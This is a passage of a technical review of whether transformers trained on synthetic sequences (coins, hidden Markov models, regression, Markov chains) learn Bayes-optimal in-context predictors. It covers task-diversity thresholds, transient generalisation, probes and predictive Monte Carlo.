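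Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the absolute difference between the entropy of the model's forecast and that of the best forecast, averaged over positions. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an error of 0.003 bits. However, a forecast can have the right entropy and still be badly wrong. For a coin, forecasts of a 0.18 and a 0.82 chance of heads both have an entropy of 0.68 bits, but if the first is right, the second has a divergence of 1.40 bits from it. They therefore also compared the full distributions, and reported a divergence of about 0.0008 nats (0.0012 bits) for new inputs.

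There are too many pairings for a lookup table. But the best rule for this task is simply to spread the probability evenly over the outputs that have not appeared. A network could learn that rule without representing any pairing, so the match is less impressive than the figure of $10^{18}$ hypotheses suggests.

Their second task needs more computation. In a *hidden Markov model*, a hidden state changes from step to step according to a transition table, and each state emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. Suppose there are two states, equally likely at the start, and each persists with probability 0.9. The first emits the symbol A with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. After one A, the probability of the first state is 0.8. The state may change before the next symbol, which lowers this to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. A second A raises it to $0.592/(0.592+0.052)$,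 or 0.92. The forward algorithm repeats these two steps for every symbol.

Agarwal and colleagues used five states and drew new tables for every sequence. Each prompt began with an encoding of the tables, so the network had to track the hidden state but did not have to learn the tables from the symbols. This differs from forecasting an ordinary Markov chain with an unknown table. Over the 20 positions used in training, a transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits. The error grew to 0.0125 bits with 30 positions and 0.029 with 50. Shuffling the names of the hidden states made almost no difference. A feed-forward network of the same size, given the whole sequence but without attention, had an error of about 0.4 bits.

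Not all transformers achieve such a small error. In a comparison of architectures, another transformer of about 2.7 million parameters had an error of 0.049 bits on the same task, roughly 650 times as large. Mamba, a recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input, had an error of 0.024 bits, and an LSTM had an error of 0.41 bits. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba is better suited to this kind of tracking, but their own better transformer had a much smaller error than Mamba. They acknowledge that these results reflect how they trained each architecture, and that other training might narrow the differences.

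Two of their figures for the hidden Markov task also conflict. They report an average divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small limits the distance to about 0.007. Either at least one of the figures is wrong, or they come from different averages.

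### What the network can represent and what it learns

A network can miss the optimum because no setting of its weights reaches it, or because training has not found a good setting. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound on the gap that has separate terms for the limits of the network and of its training data.

Their theorem covers a simplified transformer for regression. It turns each example in the prompt into $m$ numbers, averages these over the examples, and computes a forecast from the averages and the new input. Giving every example equal weight makes sense here because the examples are exchangeable. If training uses $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each, the expected gap is at most of the order of

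$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of input variables plus one, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the best forecast changes with the examples. The first term is the approximation error, which shrinks as $m$ grows. The other two come from limited training data. A larger $m$ increases the middle term because the network has more to learn.

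With one input variable and $\alpha = 1$, the first term is $1/m$, and the best choice of $m$ is about $\sqrt{pN}$. The main part of the bound is then $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves it. With eight input variables, the same increase lowers it by only 22%. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights that fit the data best, so it does not account for failures of optimisation.

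Wakayama and Suzuki then trained an ordinary transformer with GPT-2's architecture on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression. A formula containing both $p$ and $N$ explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because they varied both quantities, so a formula that omitted one was bound to do badly. With enough training, the network's error closely followed that of the Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture. After a few examples in the prompt, it also approached the error of a predictor that knew which family had generated the prompt.

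### The hidden code

Feder and Urbanke's results show that the difficulty depends heavily on the source. On coins, a two-layer transformer with about 117,000 parameters was almost optimal. Its total gap over 256 forecasts was 0.0017 bits with the two-bias prior and indistinguishable from zero with the uniform prior.

The 16-symbol source with a new hidden code for every sequence was much harder. The table gives the regret after 1,024 symbols for two training runs with different random seeds.

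| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret, run 1 (bits) | Regret, run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayes-optimal predictor | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |

A predictor that ignores the pairing has a regret of 0.124 bits, so the two-layer models gained almost nothing from the hidden structure. The eight-layer models, with about 26 million parameters, came within 0.0024 and 0.0018 bits of the optimum.

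That last comparison makes the networks look slightly better than they are. After 256 symbols, their gaps were still 0.025 and 0.022 bits. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this stage is the hardest because the symbols so far make some codes more likely than others but don't yet identify one, so the exact weight given to each code matters most. Over the whole sequence, the eight-layer models lost 9.6 and 8.5 bits more than the Bayes-optimal predictor. That predictor itself loses 27.5 bits because it doesn't know the code, so the networks' loss from not knowing it was about a third larger than necessary.

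The shared-base source, in which all transition rows derive from one hidden distribution, gave a similar result. After 64 symbols, the gaps were up to 0.22 bits for the two-layer models and below 0.007 bits for the eight-layer models.

A trained network may fall short of the optimum because it is too small or because it has seen too little data. Training a network of the same size for longer helps tell which. If the network can represent the optimum and has only seen too little data, the gap should keep shrinking, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences, whereas it should level off if the network is too small.

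Feder and Urbanke report both patterns. For the two-layer model in run 1, four times as much training reduced the gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which they attribute to a lack of capacity. For the eight-layer model in the same run, doubling the training reduced the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Part of this drop could come from gradually lowering the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) during training.

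A gap that levels off during training does not prove that a model lacks capacity. In run 1 of the four-layer model, four times as much training barely changed the gap, from 0.071 to 0.069 bits, but in run 2 the gap fell from 0.037 to 0.019 bits with the same architecture. Run 1 had evidently got stuck at a worse solution than the architecture can reach. The two-layer models could have got stuck too, although both of their runs levelled off at about the same gap.

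For Markov sources whose memory length varies, Feder and Urbanke cite Zhou and colleagues, who derived weights with which a transformer implements context-tree weighting exactly. If a trained network of the same size and design predicts less well than context-tree weighting, the cause is its training, because the architecture can implement that method.

### Tests beyond the learning curve

A close match on ordinary test sequences does not show what the network has learned, so Feder and Urbanke calculated what the Bayes-optimal predictor would do in more specific situations and checked whether the transformer did the same.

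When a symbol first appears in the shared-base source, only the other symbols provide evidence of what comes next. In this situation, at source depth 1 and after 64 symbols, the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss was 0.799 bits lower than a uniform guess's, and an eight-layer transformer's was 0.793 bits lower. Feder and Urbanke also trained a transformer on a source whose rows share no unknown base, where a uniform forecast is best at a symbol's first appearance. That network's forecasts were within about 0.0005 bits of uniform there. The networks therefore transferred evidence between contexts only when their training made this useful.

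When a symbol appears again, a model can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. To measure the value of this copying, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on the same sequences with everything after the first symbol shuffled, so it could learn frequencies but not which symbols follow which. The normally trained transformer's loss was 0.263 bits lower than that of the transformer trained on shuffled sequences when both were tested on unshuffled sequences of source depth 3, after 64 symbols. The difference between Bayesian predictors with and without access to order was 0.262 bits.

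At depth 0, the order of the symbols carries no information, so a predictor that allows for patterns predicts slightly worse than one that doesn't. The transformers matched the Bayes-optimal predictor less closely here. After 32 symbols, the extra loss from allowing for patterns was 0.031 bits for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 0.067 and 0.061 bits for the two transformer runs.

These tests use sources from the training family. Outside it, the training loss does not determine what a network will do.

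In the shuffled-code test that the first section described, the reference predictor still treats every symbol as a pair from two independent chains. It ends up with the best description of that kind, and its long-run regret is

$$H(U'\mid U) + H(V'\mid V) - H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the two supposed states, a prime marks the next step, and $H$ is the entropy of the next states given the current ones. This is the information that two separate chains cannot use. For source depth 4, the formula gives 2.237 bits, slightly below the 2.299 and 2.309 bits that the reference predictor and the transformer had reached after 1,024 symbols. The agreement was poorer earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols, the two-layer transformer was 0.209 bits worse than the reference, and the four-layer ones were about 0.062 bits worse.

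In another test, one or both of the source's two chains switched to new transition tables after 256 symbols, with no signal to either predictor. Since the chains are independent, changing both should add exactly twice as much regret as changing one. For the transformer, twice the effect of one change was 0.345 bits, and the measured effect of two was 0.350. Any predictor that handles the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the total regret is a better test of whether the transformer adapts at the right speed. With both tables changed, the total regret at the end of the sequence was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the reference.

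A similar test on coins came out differently. Feder and Urbanke took the transformer trained only on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and gave it a coin that switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. By then, zeros lead by about 77, so the reference predictor's odds in favour of 0.2 are around $4^{77}$ to one. A hundred tosses later, it usually still forecasts about 0.2. The transformer recovered sooner, and its loss at that point was 0.174 bits per toss lower than the reference's. (It did better because the reference is optimal only for coins that never change.)

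A likely explanation is that training put no pressure on the network to distinguish a lead of 20 zeros from a lead of 77. The correct forecast is 0.2 to ten decimal places in both cases, and training sequences almost never erase either lead. So the network was evidently not tracking the odds that Bayes' rule requires, even though its total gap from the optimum over 256 forecasts was only 0.0017 bits.

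### Different algorithms with the same forecasts

Whether a predictor is Bayes-optimal depends only on its forecasts, not on how it computes them. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean and the ridge estimate are the same formula, so no test of forecasts can distinguish them. Gradient descent is a different procedure, but it can produce nearly the same forecasts.

To fit a regression by gradient descent, start with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most reduces the squared error on the examples. With step size $\eta$, the first step gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the forecast for a new input $x$ is

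$$w^\top x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

After one step of gradient descent from zero, a linear model predicts a weighted sum of the earlier targets, with each target weighted in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. An attention layer computes weighted sums of this kind, especially in a simplified version that omits the usual rescaling of the weights. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers learn regression in context by carrying out such gradient descent steps as the data pass through the layers.

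We can compare the two methods along the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, the directions in which the input data vary independently. Each direction has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, which is large if the examples carry a lot of information about that direction. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. After $k$ steps, gradient descent multiplies it by $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$.

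In an example with two directions, the eigenvalues are 8 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and gradient descent takes 15 steps of size 0.1. Ridge regression multiplies the two coefficients by 0.97 and 0.80, and gradient descent multiplies them by 1.00 and 0.79. If the new input has independent entries with variance 1, gradient descent adds about 0.001 to the unavoidable expected squared error of 0.23. A researcher who looked only at average error would need a very precise measurement to tell which method a network was using.

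The methods give very different results if all the inputs are doubled. The eigenvalues become 32 and 4, and ridge regression multiplies the coefficients by 0.99 and 0.94. Gradient descent with the same step size overshoots further at every step, and after 15 steps its first coefficient is more than 100,000 times too large. A network that still gave sensible forecasts could not be using this version of gradient descent, though it could be using one that adjusts its step size.

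Such tests work only because they put the network outside its training conditions, which makes failures hard to interpret. A network that breaks down on inputs twice the usual size may have been running gradient descent, or it may have learned an approximation to the Bayesian formula that is accurate only at the usual size.

### Evidence from inside the network

Internal activations can reveal differences between histories that lead to the same forecast. For a coin with a uniform prior, the best forecast is 1/2 both after a one and a zero and after 50 ones and 50 zeros. If the next toss is a one, the forecast should rise to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.505 in the second. A recurrent network has to store something that distinguishes the two histories, because it cannot access the earlier tosses again. A transformer can, so it could in principle make the right forecast now and compute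 the difference between the histories later.

Researchers use a *linear probe* to look for a stored posterior. They record the network's activations on many sequences, fit a linear formula that predicts the known posterior from them, and test the formula on new sequences. In 2024, Shai and colleagues did this for small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models. A linear formula could recover the probabilities of the hidden states (the *belief state*), even for a source whose possible belief states form a fractal pattern.

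Agarwal and colleagues probed for a single number, the entropy of the posterior. In their hidden Markov task, a linear probe on Mamba's final layer explained 40% of the variation in entropy, compared with 0.4% for the LSTM, which failed the task. Mamba's activations also formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. The entropy probe is less informative in the pairing task. When every input is new, the entropy depends only on how many pairs have already appeared, so a probe could predict it from the position in the sequence alone.

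Disabling parts of a network shows whether its performance depends on them. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer for the hidden Markov task with no attention in its top two layers. Its entropy error was 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 positions, but rose to 0.56 bits at 30 positions and 1.79 bits at 50. The maximum possible entropy for five states is 2.32 bits. So a network can be close to optimal at the lengths it was trained on without learning a procedure that works on longer sequences. In the pairing task, removing any one layer of the trained model increased the error more than tenfold. This shows that the model depends on all its layers, but a model that computed its forecasts in some other way would too.

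Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what followed, and that the feed-forward layers convert the counts into a forecast suited to the prior. They did not look inside their networks.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the posterior, but the network might not use it. A researcher can test this by changing the activations so that the probe reads a different posterior, then checking whether the forecast changes to match. In the two-state example, after one A the first state has probability 0.8 and the best forecast for another A is 0.64. If the researcher swaps the two states' probabilities in the activations, the forecast should fall to 0.36. If it stays at 0.64, the network is computing its forecast from other information.

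## Finding out which prior the model has learned

Most of the experiments so far drew a new latent task for every training sequence, so the network had only one prior to learn. When researchers reuse a fixed set of $M$ tasks instead, the network can learn either the memorising or the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor has the lower training loss at every $M$, but Raventós and colleagues found that trained networks match it only when $M$ is small.

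### The task-diversity threshold

Their main network for the eight-dimensional regression task had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. They varied $M$ up to $2^{20}$ and tested each network on new sequences from its training tasks and on tasks it wasn't trained on.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error was close to the memorising predictor's in both tests, so it was near-optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, the generalising predictor for this problem. With 32,768 tasks, it solved new tasks as well as ridge regression and much better than the memorising predictor.

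The memorising predictor approaches ridge regression slowly as the number of training tasks grows, because random vectors are sparse in eight dimensions. By a rough calculation, even with 32,768 training vectors, the nearest one to a typical new vector is about 0.95 away, compared with a typical vector length of about 2.8. So on a new task the memorising predictor has to use a wrong vector or an average of several. Raventós and colleagues tested networks on new tasks that lay on the path between two training vectors. At the midpoint, a network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the memorising predictor. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

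The error appears to change gradually with $M$. Giving the networks more sequences from the same tasks produced a sharper result. For $M$ between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$, the extra data made their forecasts less like those of ridge regression, as one would expect, but from $2^{15}$ tasks upwards it made them more like those forecasts. The *task-diversity threshold* is the value of $M$ at which the effect reverses, here between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$. Larger batches and more updates gave the same threshold.

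This is odd because a network that learned to recognise the $2^{15}$ training tasks, as the memorising predictor does, would have had a lower loss on them than ridge regression, and each task appeared in about 3,900 training sequences. The log-loss argument in the first section depends on optimisation reaching the minimum. Here it evidently didn't, and as a result the networks did better on new tasks.

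The networks trained on more tasks may just have needed longer training. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a four-layer network, which had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. With up to about $2^{10}$ tasks, its forecasts first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The number of updates before this turn grew roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks. If that trend had continued, networks with more tasks would also have turned within two million updates, but they didn't. Quadrupling the training time also left the threshold unchanged. This is evidence against slow training as the whole explanation, although no finite run can rule out a much later turn.

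Several other things move the threshold:

- **Dimension.** With 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and the ratio of signal to noise held fixed, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$. It doubled each time the dimension did, while the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially.
- **Model size.** More layers or wider embeddings raised the threshold of the small network. Wider embeddings made no difference to the main one.
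- **Weight decay.** A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, but also made the forecasts worse.

Raventós and colleagues compared the network with the best predictor for a blurred version of the finite prior, with a small Gaussian cloud around each training vector. A network might have such a prior if it memorised the tasks imprecisely. They chose the cloud width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, and the network still did better. That rules out round clouds centred exactly on the training vectors, but not every form of imprecise memory. Adding clouds also makes the whole prior wider than the true distribution, and a prior with centres closer to zero would offset this.

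### Whether to call this Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian". They use "Bayesian" to mean inference with the training tasks as the prior, which is what the log-loss argument implies. The term is correct in that sense, because the network departs from the optimal predictor for its training data, and this departure is why it does better on new tasks.

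*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replies that ridge regression is itself Bayes-optimal for the Gaussian distribution that the training tasks came from. The paper argues for asking under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

Calling a network "Bayesian for some prior" is a weak claim unless something fixes the prior in advance. Here, the prior is a Gaussian that was specified independently and that the network never saw in full. The training data alone don't explain why the network learned this prior, so an explanation also has to cover how networks learn. A statistician who saw 32,768 vectors that looked like Gaussian draws wouldn't conclude that no others exist, but they would have seen each vector about 3,900 times, with 16 examples each time, and would surely have noticed the repetition. Their sensible forecast for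 another sequence from the same source would still be close to the memorising predictor's.

### Generalisation that fades

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens during training. It uses almost the same regression task, with a noise variance of 0.125 instead of 0.25, and a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. By the end of training, the forecasts of networks trained on up to 128 tasks were close to the memorising predictor's, and those of networks trained on 362 or more were close to ridge regression's. This threshold is far below the $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks that Raventós and colleagues found, so it doesn't depend on the regression problem alone.

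For networks trained on between 16 and 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell during training towards ridge regression's and then rose to the memorising predictor's. Singh and colleagues had already seen this pattern, called *transient generalisation*, in a classification task, and Panwar and colleagues had seen it in regression. A researcher would therefore conclude that such a network had learned the full Gaussian prior if training stopped early, but the finite prior if it continued.

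Carroll and colleagues also found this pattern using an analysis that did not specify the predictors in advance. They recorded every network's forecasts on the same 512 sequences throughout training and extracted the two directions in which those forecasts varied most. The second direction largely corresponded to the difference between the memorising predictor and ridge regression. At intermediate $M$, the path of the networks' forecasts curved towards ridge regression on the way to the memorising predictor. The two directions together explained only 27.5% of the variation.

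Their explanation borrows from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The inference here is over the network's weights instead of latent tasks. After $n$ training samples, the posterior probability of the weights around a given solution is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\big(-(n\ell + \lambda\log n)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average log loss in nats and $\lambda$, its *local learning coefficient*, measures its complexity. Roughly, $\lambda$ counts how many parameters have to take precise values. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution with a higher loss can dominate at first and lose later.

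For example, suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 nats higher per sample and a $\lambda$ lower by 50. It is favoured while $0.01n < 50\log n$, which holds until about 54,000 samples. With a loss difference of 0.001, it is favoured until about 670,000. Adding training tasks shrinks the loss difference and makes memorising more complex, and both delay the switch to memorising.

To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a trained solution. For memorising networks, the estimate increased with $M$ and passed the value for ridge regression at about the diversity where transient generalisation began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a network that stores more and more vectors. They suggest that networks trained on more than 32 tasks may only partly implement the memorising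 predictor.

The theory also implies that networks should always move away from ridge regression eventually, because some loss difference remains at every finite $M$. But the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained above the threshold never did. They list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and differences between gradient descent and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, and leave the question open.

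### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues turned a similar trade-off into a formula for the network's forecasts. They trained transformers on urns, regression and a classification task, and treated training as inference over two hypotheses, the memorising and the generalising predictor. After $N$ training updates, the forecast is

$$P(x \mid h) = \sigma(\eta)\,P_{\text{mem}}(x \mid h) + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,P_{\text{gen}}(x \mid h), \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

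$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

$\Delta L(M)$ is the generalising predictor's average extra loss on training sequences. An ideal reasoner would gain that much evidence from every sequence, so the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Networks learn more slowly, and their loss falls as a power of the amount of training. The exponent $1-\alpha$ accounts for this.

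The second term of $\eta$ is a prior against complicated predictors. To measure the complexity $K$, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs with several programs, and used the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor has to store all $M$ tasks, so its file grows with $M$, while the generalising predictor's does not. Early in training this prior outweighs the evidence and the network generalises, but later the evidence can become strong enough that the network memorises instead.

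The formula has three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, fitted to the forecasts of some of the networks in each setting. Across 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension, it accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression forecasts, agreed with 92% of the classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn forecasts. These fits are very good, but over most values of $N$ and $M$ a network clearly follows one predictor or the other, so the main achievement is locating the boundary between the two correctly.

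Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the training time at which memorising takes over:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the loss difference would quadruple this time. More tasks also increase the numerator, so $N^*$ grows faster than linearly with $M$, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed in the urn task. When the two predictors are almost identical, $N^*$ is very large. The task-diversity threshold could then just be the number of tasks above which the switch would take longer than anyone trains.

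Their urn experiments support that reading. Even at high task diversity, the forecasts moved slowly towards the memorising predictor's, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that further training only brings such networks closer to the generalising predictor. But the urn result doesn't settle what happens in regression, where Carroll and colleagues also saw networks stay at ridge regression.

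The weight $\sigma(\eta)$ in the formula depends on the training and stays the same for every prompt, whereas a Bayesian who was unsure which of two priors applied would update that weight with each example. In the earlier case with training slopes +1 and −1, a prompt of ten examples, all with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, gives a memorising estimate of 1 for the slope and a generalising estimate of 0.49. With $\eta = -2$, the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.12, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.55. But the ten examples favour the Gaussian prior by about 41 to one, so a Bayesian who began with the same weights would be over 99% sure of that prior and would answer 0.49.

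So if a network averages the two predictors with fixed weights, its forecasts during the transition are generally not the posterior predictive for any prior. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks and suggest new tasks as a next step. Testing prompts like the one above would show whether the weight changes with the evidence.

### Four algorithms for Markov chains

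Networks trained on Markov chains can also differ in which statistics they use. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a finite set of chains and identified four algorithms. Each algorithm either memorises or generalises, and uses the frequencies of either single symbols or transitions between neighbouring symbols.

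The sequence A B A B A A B A from the second section separates all four. Suppose one training chain switches symbol with probability 0.9 at each step and the other with probability 0.1. Both visit A and B equally often in the long run.

| Algorithm | What it does with the sequence | Forecast for B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from symbols | Counts 3 Bs in 8 symbols | 0.40 |
| Generalise from transitions | Counts 3 Bs after 4 earlier As | 0.67 |
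| Memorise, identify by symbols | Cannot tell the two chains apart | 0.50 |
| Memorise, identify by transitions | Recognises the chain that switches often | 0.90 |

The two generalising forecasts use the add-one rule. The last algorithm is the best of the four for a sequence from one of the training chains, and generalising from transitions is the best for a sequence from a new chain.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) worked out how a two-layer transformer implements each algorithm and what determines which one it uses. Their chains had ten symbols. Every network began by generalising from symbol frequencies. Networks trained on few chains then memorised them, first from symbol frequencies and later from transitions. Above about 94 chains, networks instead jumped to generalising from transitions. At intermediate numbers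 of chains, this ability later faded as the network memorised the chains.

The first threshold depends on which of two parts of the network develops faster, the one that stores the chains or the circuit that generalises from transitions. Storing the chains takes longer when there are more of them, while the circuit forms after about the same number of updates whatever $M$ is. Gibson and colleagues slowed the circuit's learning without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds. Some soon generalised from transitions, while others still hadn't after 50,000 updates, so the training data and architecture together do not determine which prior a network learns here.

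Gibson and colleagues put a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which they expect a network never to memorise. They extrapolated this number from the time between the appearance of generalisation and its replacement by memorisation, which grew with $M$ in a way that would become infinite near 7,000. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the networks had memorised, gave about 5,000. They attribute the limit to capacity, mainly in the final feed-forward block, which has to turn a compact description of the chain into its transition probabilities. In a reduced model, removing one hidden layer from that block lowered the limit by a factor of ten. If they are right, limited capacity explains why fading stops, at least for Markov chains, and would also explain why larger networks have higher thresholds in regression.

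The two ways of using transitions rely on different mechanisms inside the network. To generalise, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them. To memorise, it combines information from all neighbouring pairs into a single vector, which later layers use to retrieve a stored chain. Results from linear decoders suggested that this vector represents the posterior over the training chains. Gibson and colleagues then ran a causal test of the kind described at the end of the previous section. They took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network's forecasts then followed the first chain's transition table. This is good evidence that something like a posterior over tasks drives the forecasts of memorising networks.

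### The shape of the training distribution

A network that generalises perfectly still has a prior, namely the distribution its training tasks came from, and the tails of that distribution affect how it handles unusual tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound on how far a Bayes-optimal predictor's posterior is from the true task $\theta^*$ after $T$ observations. The part that depends on the prior density $\pi$ is proportional to

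$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}.$$

A task with a low prior density therefore takes more examples to learn. Suppose the true slope in a one-dimensional regression is ten standard deviations from zero. The negative log prior density at that slope is about 51 under a Gaussian prior, but about 10 under a much heavier-tailed Student's $t$ prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance.

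Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression vectors from Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions, then tested them on vectors whose average was shifted away from zero. With unlimited training tasks, training on the Gaussian worked better for small shifts, and training on heavy-tailed distributions worked better for large ones. The advantage of heavy-tailed training disappeared when there were few training tasks, as their theory also implies, because a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution represents its tails poorly.

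The number of tasks also mattered more when observations depended strongly on the distant past. In one process with long memory, cutting training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error. When the memory was shorter, the same cut barely changed the error.

The bound applies to an ideal Bayesian predictor, so it can't show that a trained network is one. The experiments do show that what a network learns about new tasks depends on the distribution of tasks as well as their number.

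### Reading the prior from the model's own continuations

All these studies identify a network's prior by comparing its forecasts with those of a few candidate predictors. Even with perfect measurements, this can identify the wrong prior, because different priors can give the same forecast. For the coin with 5 ones and 27 zeros, a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(6, 28), while a Beta(55, 253) prior, which is already concentrated around a bias of 0.18, gives Beta(60, 280). Both posteriors have mean 6/34 and so give the same forecast for the next toss, but their standard deviations are 0.064 and 0.021 respectively.

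After another 1, the forecast rises to 0.20 under the uniform prior but only to 0.179 under the other. By de Finetti's theorem, the forecasts after every possible history would together determine the prior. Comparisons on a limited set of short prompts, often averaged into one number, lose much of this information.

Aswadi and colleagues recover it with *predictive Monte Carlo*, a method that Fortini and Petrone had introduced in statistics. It needs only the network's ability to generate data. For a coin, it works as follows:

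1. Give the network a prompt, such as the 32 tosses above.
2. Draw the next toss at random with the probability that the network forecasts, add it to the sequence, and repeat many times.
3. Compute the fraction of ones in the completed sequence. This is one estimate of the coin's bias.
4. Go back to the original prompt and generate a new continuation. After many repetitions, the estimates together approximate the network's posterior.

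With an empty prompt, the same steps give the network's prior.

The estimates differ because early tosses influence later ones. An ideal network with a uniform prior raises its forecast from 6/34 to 7/35 if the first generated toss is a one, and lowers it to 6/35 if the toss is a zero. Each continuation therefore settles at its own long-run frequency of ones. De Finetti's theorem implies that these frequencies are draws from the posterior.

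The continuations have to be long, because stopping an ideal network after 32 further tosses would give estimates with a standard deviation of 0.046, which understates the network's uncertainty. After 1,000 further tosses, the standard deviation would be 0.063, close to the true value of 0.064. For the network that Aswadi and colleagues trained on coins, the recovered prior was close to uniform and the recovered posterior close to Beta(6, 28).

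For regression, the researcher draws each new input at random, samples its target from the network's forecast distribution, and then fits a regression vector to the whole sequence by least squares. For Markov chains, the researcher uses the table of transition frequencies as the estimate, smoothing it slightly for rare symbols.

Aswadi and colleagues used the method on networks trained with different numbers of tasks. With eight regression tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated near the eight training vectors, as it should be for a memorising network. As $M$ grew, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorising reference towards the generalising one in all three families, so the task-diversity threshold is not an artefact of comparing forecasts. Transient generalisation also appeared, with 32 tasks for regression and urns and eight for Markov chains. On urns, with prompts of 16 draws,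 only comparing posteriors revealed the threshold.

Aswadi and colleagues found an exception when they gave the regression network trained on eight tasks a prompt of eight examples from a new task. The recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising reference. In the same kind of test on urns and Markov chains, the posterior matched the memorising reference, though less clearly for Markov chains.

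There are two possible explanations. The network may have a third posterior on prompts from unfamiliar tasks, which would be unsurprising, since training never penalised its predictions on them. Or the method may have failed. Predictive Monte Carlo assumes that the network's continuations are exchangeable, at least in the long run (the martingale tests on language models in a later section check a related condition). If the network began by continuing the unfamiliar task but gradually shifted towards one of its eight training vectors, the completed sequence would follow no single regression vector. The least-squares fit would then be a blend that didn't reflect the network's posterior at any point.

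Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the assumption holds for this network. Fortini and colleagues tried a similar check on TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial datasets to make predictions for tables of data. The check needed so many simulated continuations that the results were inconclusive.

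## What a match in a small model implies about a large one

Nobody can calculate the best forecast for ordinary text, so getting from a small model to a large one takes an argument. It has five premises:

1. Researchers train both the small and the large model to minimise log loss on the next token.
2. A posterior predictive minimises this loss.
3. Training brings the model close to the minimum.
4. The prompt resembles the training data.
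5. The output we read is still the forecast that the model learned in pretraining, the initial training on text.

If all five premises hold, the large model's forecast is close to a posterior predictive. A match in a small model is mainly evidence that training gets close to the minimum. The researcher usually makes the other four premises true by design in a small experiment, but each needs checking for a language model.

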